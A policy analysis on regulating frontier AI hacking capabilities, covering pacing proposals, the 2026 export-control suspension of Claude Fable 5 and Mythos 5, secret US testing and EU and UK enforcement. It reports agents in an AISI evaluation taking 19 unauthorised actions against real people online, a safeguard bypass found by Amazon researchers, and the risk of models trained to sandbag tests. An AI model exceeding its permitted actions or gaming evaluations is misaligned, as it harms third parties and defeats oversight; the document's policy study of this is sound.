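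Amodei's account is an anecdote from someone with a stake in the matter, though it is plausible for practices that demand little of a developer. It is less plausible for a long delay. In the two-developer example, a developer would delay while its rival released only if a good reputation were worth more than 10 to it.

### Incentives when officials follow the field

Sector-wide oversight removes most of the reasons to manipulate a test, because no individual company faces a penalty or delay over the results. But it also removes a deterrent to being the first to develop a dangerous ability. The developer that does so collects the revenue, while hospitals and software makers pay for the extra defences.

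Suppose better defences halve all the harm in the example. If both developers release, outsiders now suffer 10 instead of 20, which is a large benefit. But the developers' own gains and losses haven't changed, so both still release. Persuading them both to delay would reduce the harm by a further 8, but preparation alone gives them no reason to delay.

Tracking the whole field also gives developers an excuse. Once officials report that several models can carry out an attack, each developer can argue that its own marginal capability is close to zero. This may be true, as in the example, where a second release raises the harm only from 18 to 20. If both companies release on the same day, each can truthfully say that its decision added just 2, given what the other did, even though the two decisions together raised the harm from 4 to 20. Google DeepMind's reasoning about similar public models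 has this weakness if every developer adopts it.

The advantage of tracking the whole field is that developers have less reason to hide results. Nobody would delay a release over a high score reported to an agency that only tracks trends. Anthropic's rewritten policy is weak evidence that removing a penalty makes developers more candid. Anthropic dropped the unconditional commitments and introduced Risk Reports, which describe its models' abilities and safeguards in more detail, but it made both changes at once and for several reasons.

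Commercial secrecy would remain under either approach. Anthropic removes sensitive details from its public reports, and since July 2026 it has guaranteed access to the complete versions for at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. OpenAI published its perplexity figures, which measure how poorly a model predicts text, to promote a common standard, even though competitors could learn from them. A company that saw no such benefit might keep similar figures private.

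### Attempts at joint restraint

In 2026, people inside the leading companies began asking for restraint that would apply to all of them. In July, 1,171 employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), stating that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and legal tools for controlling the pace, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown.

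In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested starting with rules for American developers, which they expected to slow Chinese companies too by leaving them less to copy or steal.

In his September essay, Amodei argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in each company, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and cooperation with China on safety.

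OpenAI began with its own work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company linked its new caution to the Hugging Face break-in and to Astra's hacking ability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has also taken employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would agree not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. He wanted to base the limits on perplexity and other measurements. He didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Altman endorsed the idea and linked it to the voluntary White House accord that six technology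 companies had signed in September, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on 30 November, hours after Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The comparison below draws on two Diario TI articles, the earlier one and *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

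| | OpenAI's proposal | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits? | Developers, by agreement | A qualified agency such as CAISSI, under a law |
| What would they measure? | Perplexity, with other evaluations | Capability, with no values proposed yet |
| What must a developer show before going further? | Adequate safeguards, starting with people's ability to monitor the model | Matching improvements in safety |
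| Who checks? | Not stated | Government agencies or licensed outside testers |
| What if a developer doesn't comply? | Not stated | Regulators could block training, internal use or release |

Amodei also wants an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to develop the next one, except for safety work. He argues that self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that ignored the limits could endanger the public. His timing was also political. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, though President Trump might still resist a bill.

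The two-developer example supports Amodei on this point. Companies that care only about their own returns wouldn't agree to common limits or keep to them. Companies that also care about the harm might, but each would need to know that the others were complying. OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That pause and Anthropic's six-week postponement of training suggest that developers will sometimes slow down on their own. But both delays were short, and the companies themselves are the main source on how much they lost by delaying.

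Perplexity would be an awkward basis for a shared limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two equally good models have the same total prediction error, 936 units, on the same text. If one divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,560, their errors per token are 0.72 and 0.60. A limit that stops models below 0.70 would stop only the second. Dividing the error by the number of characters instead would remove this bias.

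A limit based on perplexity alone would also be a poor way to control AI hacking capabilities. It would have done little to restrain OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when perplexity hardly changed.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen instead propose measuring how companies use their computing power. Each company would log its work in hours of chip use and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In their illustration, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They warn that the basic method wouldn't withstand companies' attempts to cheat, but estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Such a check could reassure rivals that a slowdown was real, though it wouldn't show whether a particular model was good at hacking.

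Any private agreement would also raise a question of competition law. American and European law both restrict agreements between rivals that reduce competition, and a promise to hold back better products could be one. A safety motive may not make such a promise legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because it protected the public from unsafe work. European law allows some restrictive agreements if they bring sufficient benefits to consumers and meet other conditions.

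A pacing agreement differs from an ordinary cartel if it costs its members money, as joint delay does in the example. But companies could also profit from a delay by selling older models at high prices for longer, so a competition authority would have to work out whether they were losing or making money. Agreeing on how to test models is less legally risky than agreeing on when to release them. A law that set the limits would avoid most of the legal risk, because the companies would be following a public rule rather than a private agreement.

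## Who can enforce the rules, and against whom

A public limit on AI models works only if someone has the legal power to enforce it. No American law gives officials a general power to hold back a model because it is good at hacking. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules to force two leading models offline three days after their launch.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

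Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing. The US government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, officials tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed. Anthropic says nobody told it why officials wanted a pause.

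The directive arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter covered any transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

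The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, relays a Reuters report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited possible use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that the evidence it had seen showed only a narrow weakness. It later reported that eight other models, including some of its own older and cheaper ones, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. It argued that new releases would stop across the industry if every developer had to withdraw a model over such a finding. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

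On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 restriction, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. He withdrew both on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the withdrawal letter as saying that a licence was "no longer required". Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

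- detect and address security risks on its own initiative
- cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones
- report malicious activity to the government

The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Lutnick said publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

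Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts more harmless programming work. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The public can't check this against CAISI's own assessment, because the administration had reportedly told CAISI that month to stop publishing its assessments. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the suspension mainly produced a fix for one technique and a set of promises.

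### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the department's own export regulations let it require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Commerce used a rule about particular countries to restrict all foreign nationals. A hospital in France would have lost access under a provision aimed at governments such as Russia's and China's.

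A more basic difficulty is that someone who uses a model over the internet receives only its answers, not its parameters or code. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce treated remote access to cloud software as outside the export rules in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department the power that the June letter assumed it already had.

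Commerce could reply that access lets foreign companies copy a model by distillation, that is, by training their own model on its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with compiled software, which export rules allow a company to show foreign nationals in the United States even though experts can sometimes work back from it to the protected source code. The comparison weakens Commerce's case but doesn't defeat it, since Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories extract abilities from its models by distillation.

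Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive went beyond what the law allowed. A week later the government withdrew the directive. A future administration that issues a similar directive will face the same doubts about its legality.

### Acting without an agreed measure

The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. On 12 June officials couldn't know whether the technique would expose more of the model's abilities than the first demonstration had. An attacker could have used every extra day to write exploits, which officials couldn't take back as they could a suspension. The episode also led to commitments, including earlier government access to strong new models, that Anthropic might not otherwise have made so soon.

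But officials had no published standard for how serious a weakness must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic concedes that the industry had none either, and it drafted its severity scale for jailbreaks in response. Without a standard, neither side could show that the other was wrong. If Anthropic's comparison with eight other models was accurate, the suspension took almost nothing away from attackers, because those models stayed on sale. But Anthropic made the comparison itself and covered only what Amazon had found, and a longer search might have uncovered more.

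The legal tool also sorted people by nationality rather than by the danger they posed. On its face, the letter let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but cut off the British agencies that help test it. Because Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, defenders everywhere lost the model. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own systems.

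Lutnick's conditions mostly cover Anthropic's future conduct and include little about how strong a safeguard must be. They therefore look like a small piece of company regulation, negotiated privately with one firm. Other developers cannot tell from them what they would have to do in the same position.

On 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and delayed the public launch. Altman wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI had no legal duty to comply, but the request was harder to refuse because the government had just shut down a competitor's models.

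Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly way to use the same powers. Commerce could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them in a holding category of the export-control list, which would give all developers a common standard. Courts would still have to decide whether access is an export.

### American testers without authority

CAISI had the expertise to judge the dispute over Fable 5 but no authority to settle it. No company or federal agency is legally required to follow its advice. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and that its findings had little influence. The outcome depended more on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet secretaries and business leaders.

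It also has little money. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer counts $15 million, including half of a two-year loan, and says AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

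The American centre has been unstable too. In April the White House removed the centre's new director after four days, and his replacement resigned within months. In November the head of its parent institute was still filling in as director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff, now working under the name CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead officials to soften findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

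Despite the halt on publishing, the centre and AISI released their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. But the public most needs an independent check on the models it already uses, and most of those are American.

AISI can't compel a developer to do anything either. Its advantage is its influence within government. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and the NCSC acts on its findings. In reports on their summer models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none. This is consistent with the difference in the two bodies' resources, though it may reflect what the companies chose to report.

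The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write the American centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. A draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million. Either measure would make the centre harder to sideline, but it still could not stop a release without a separate power, such as the one the American AI Security Act would give the NSA.

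The September White House accord has a similar gap. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes its "four layers of controls and audits", which include internal evaluations, an outside audit and a review by each company's board. The Associated Press found in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor them. Existing law might help, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that publicly promised an audit and skipped it could therefore be taking a legal risk. The commission's chairman helps lead President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, but that doesn't show that he intends to use the power this way.

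### The secret testing framework

A White House official said agencies had finished designing the June order's review process by the deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House then refused to say what the process contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

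Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, covered a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the group Protect Democracy. By 9 September, a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the government had largely left open-source developers out of its preview, so the biggest companies knew rules that their smaller competitors didn't. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported that two Democratic senators asked in early October how much the industry had influenced the text, which was still secret.

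A Semafor column makes the main argument for secrecy. It compares AI with aviation in the 1920s, when nobody knew enough to certify an aircraft as safe. On this view, the review can't promise safety either, and mainly gives the government early notice of what is coming. That notice may be useful for the country's own hacking operations as well as its defences, so officials would keep it private anyway. Secrecy also protects the tests, because developers who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them or to look safer than it was.

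Those reasons support hiding the tests, but not the whole procedure. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to the export rules for encryption, under which the government published the key lengths that triggered control but kept its methods of assessment classified. She would publish which kinds of ability trigger a review, how long it can last and what decisions it can end in. Developers would get written reasons and a right of appeal, and the government would report publicly how many models it reviewed each year. If a review passed its time limit, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power.

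Her case is the stronger one on procedure, because an enemy learns nothing from a time limit, but it is weaker on thresholds. An encryption key has a definite length, whereas a hacking score depends on the harness and the token budget, so publishing a useful threshold would require publishing part of the test. Officials could instead describe the ability in words, as OpenAI does for its Critical level, and keep the measurements classified. Some uncertainty would remain near the threshold, but most developers would know whether they were close to it.

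Under the order, the NSA's director helps set the classified standard and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the government's security agencies can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already hold security clearances and don't depend on AI companies for money. The government would still make the final decision. The paper also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access. De Mooy put the number of organisations with access at roughly 100 in August, with no published rule for who qualified.

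Both proposals would improve the order without a new law, but they would still depend on companies taking part. According to a Politico report that Semafor cites, the reviews would also cover only the most advanced products of American developers.

### What the European Union can compel

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has the powers that CAISI and AISI lack. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the documents aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model and its source code for this evaluation. It can then ask the provider to reduce the risk and, if necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

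| Enforcer | Can it demand a model for testing? | Can it restrict a model? | Can it fine the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | No | No | No |
| AISI (UK) | No | No | No |
| Commerce Department (US) | Not under the export rules it used in June | By requiring export licences, if using a model counts as exporting it | For breaking export rules |
| European Commission | Yes, if the provider puts it on the EU market | Yes | Yes |

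The fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. One with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, so the maximum fine can be proportionately larger for a small developer. The fine alone may not deter a rich company. If it expects to gain €100 million by releasing a model early and thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of paying the full €600 million, the expected fine is only €60 million. The power to take the model off the European market is probably the stronger deterrent.

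The Commission could first use these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. A serious investigation takes longer than a few months, so it is too early to tell whether the Commission will be strict. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also work on areas such as research and industrial policy, and only some can evaluate a model's hacking capabilities.

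The AI Act's duties apply mainly to models that a provider puts on the European market, so a model used only inside an American company, like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, may fall outside it. The Commission can also keep a model out of Europe but can't make one available, so European officials had no way under the Act to restore Fable 5 when Washington cut it off.

### An accident at the British testing body

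Giving a government more power to test assumes that it can test safely. On 28 July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine evaluation. AISI staff had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. AISI found that in 10 of those runs (about 8%), agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet.

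AISI declared an incident, stopped its tests and contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. The following week, it published a statement and a 35-page technical report. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, summarises some of the possible contributing factors in the report. AISI had switched off some of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their models, had deliberately given the agents internet access, and hadn't explicitly told them what they mustn't do online.

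Testers usually have good reasons for the first two choices, but they also make the test more dangerous. An 8% rate is also easy to miss in a small trial. If each run had an 8% chance of going wrong, a tester who tried a challenge five times would see no problem about two times in three.

The UK's AI Security Institute changed its protocols and spoke of "a shift in the risk landscape", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). On 1 October the institute published an update on the security of its evaluations, covering both the changes already made and the work still to do. In the United States, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued practices on 16 October. Published practices can influence what customers and courts expect of a careful organisation, but they don't bind a company unless a law or contract adopts them.

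AISI responded better than OpenAI. It reacted within an hour and reported quickly, whereas OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. But each organisation gave its own account of events, and no outside body has a regular duty to inspect AISI. Proposals that bring in more testers, including the one for research centres, would mean that more places run dangerous models without safeguards. The same law should therefore set security standards for testers and require them to report accidents, whether they work for a company or the state.

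### Foreign and open-weight developers

All the enforcers in the table have less power over a developer in another country, and less still over a model whose parameters are public. Moonshot AI didn't need British or American permission to publish Kimi K3. Governments have three main tools in such cases, and each applies to a different group.

Procurement bans control what a government and its contractors use. Australia and Taiwan, for example, barred the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from official devices in early 2025. Such bans can keep sensitive data away from a foreign company, but they don't stop criminals from using its products.

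Hosting rules apply to companies that run a model for others. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still download the parameters of its models. A government could go further and forbid cloud companies to host a particular open-weight model. The American emergency order on foreign technology might support such a ban. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the order is a poor basis for the June directive because it was designed for imports, which makes it a better fit for foreign models. A hosting ban would inconvenience ordinary criminals, since the largest models need expensive hardware. It would do little against a foreign intelligence agency with its own data centre, and it would deprive small defenders of a cheap tool.

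Export controls work earlier, by limiting the chips a foreign developer can buy. If courts accepted Commerce's theory that access is an export, officials could also try to stop foreign companies from distilling American models. Both measures can slow a competitor but can't recall a finished model. They also do little about American open-weight models, because export rules exempt software that is already widely available.

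The European AI Act has the broadest formal reach. A foreign provider that puts a model with systemic risk on the European market has the same duties as a European one, and must also appoint a representative in the EU, even if the model is open-weight. But the Commission may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no offices or customers in Europe, and an order to withdraw the model would affect only European hosts and sellers.

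These tools are most useful before a developer publishes a model, while it still wants something that a government controls, such as chips, customers or cloud contracts. After publication, a government can do much more about the software that attackers will target than about the model.

### Duties on software makers and operators

A government that acts on the general trend in AI hacking capabilities can put enforceable duties on the makers and operators of vulnerable systems. An inspector has to prove only that a company left a known flaw unrepaired or failed to report an attack, not which model the attacker used or how capable it was. These companies also sell products or run services in the country that regulates them, so they can't ignore its fines as easily as an AI laboratory abroad can.

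The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies this approach to makers of hardware and software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also design products securely, repair flaws without delay and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover start on the same date, so until then manufacturers that fail to report face no penalties under the Act.

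The Act would only partly affect the many flaws discovered through Project Glasswing. Using AI to find a flaw doesn't trigger the 24-hour duty, which applies only when an attacker is using the flaw. The later duty to repair flaws without delay will matter more, and it will apply whether Claude, a rival model or a person found them.

Britain's 2018 regulations on network and information systems already require operators of essential services, such as energy, transport, water and much of the health service, to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, extends these rules to data centres and to medium and large companies that manage other organisations' computers. It requires a first report of an incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours, with fines of up to £17 million or 4% of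 worldwide turnover for the worst breaches. It also lets ministers order regulated organisations to take particular steps for national security. Ministers could use that power to turn an urgent warning from the NCSC into an instruction. Much of the detail depends on further regulations, so the bill's practical effect will come later.

| | Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Cyber-resilience rules (UK) |
|---|---|---|
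| Whom they bind | Makers, importers and sellers of digital products | Operators of essential services and, under the bill, some of their suppliers |
| What can trigger enforcement | An insecure product, a missing update or an unreported attack | Poor protection or an unreported incident |
| Important gaps | Non-commercial open-source software, most older products, medical devices under separate rules | Most small businesses, local councils, retailers and manufacturers |

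The gaps matter because AI attacks will hit poorly defended organisations first. The EU's design and repair duties generally don't cover products sold before December 2027 unless the maker substantially changes them, so a hospital may run unprotected old software for years. Volunteers who maintain free software outside a business have no duties under the Act. This exemption is sensible because fining them wouldn't produce a repair, but commercial products depend on their code. Companies that build that code into products will have to deal with its flaws, which may give them a reason to pay for maintenance.

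In Britain, cyberattacks in 2025 halted online sales at Marks & Spencer and production at Jaguar Land Rover, yet the bill's main duties don't cover retailers or carmakers. Extending them to every business would be expensive and hard to police. Small companies with no security staff would mostly gain a reporting duty they couldn't meet. Regulating the suppliers that run their systems is likely to achieve more for them, because one competent supplier can fix thousands of customers' computers at once.
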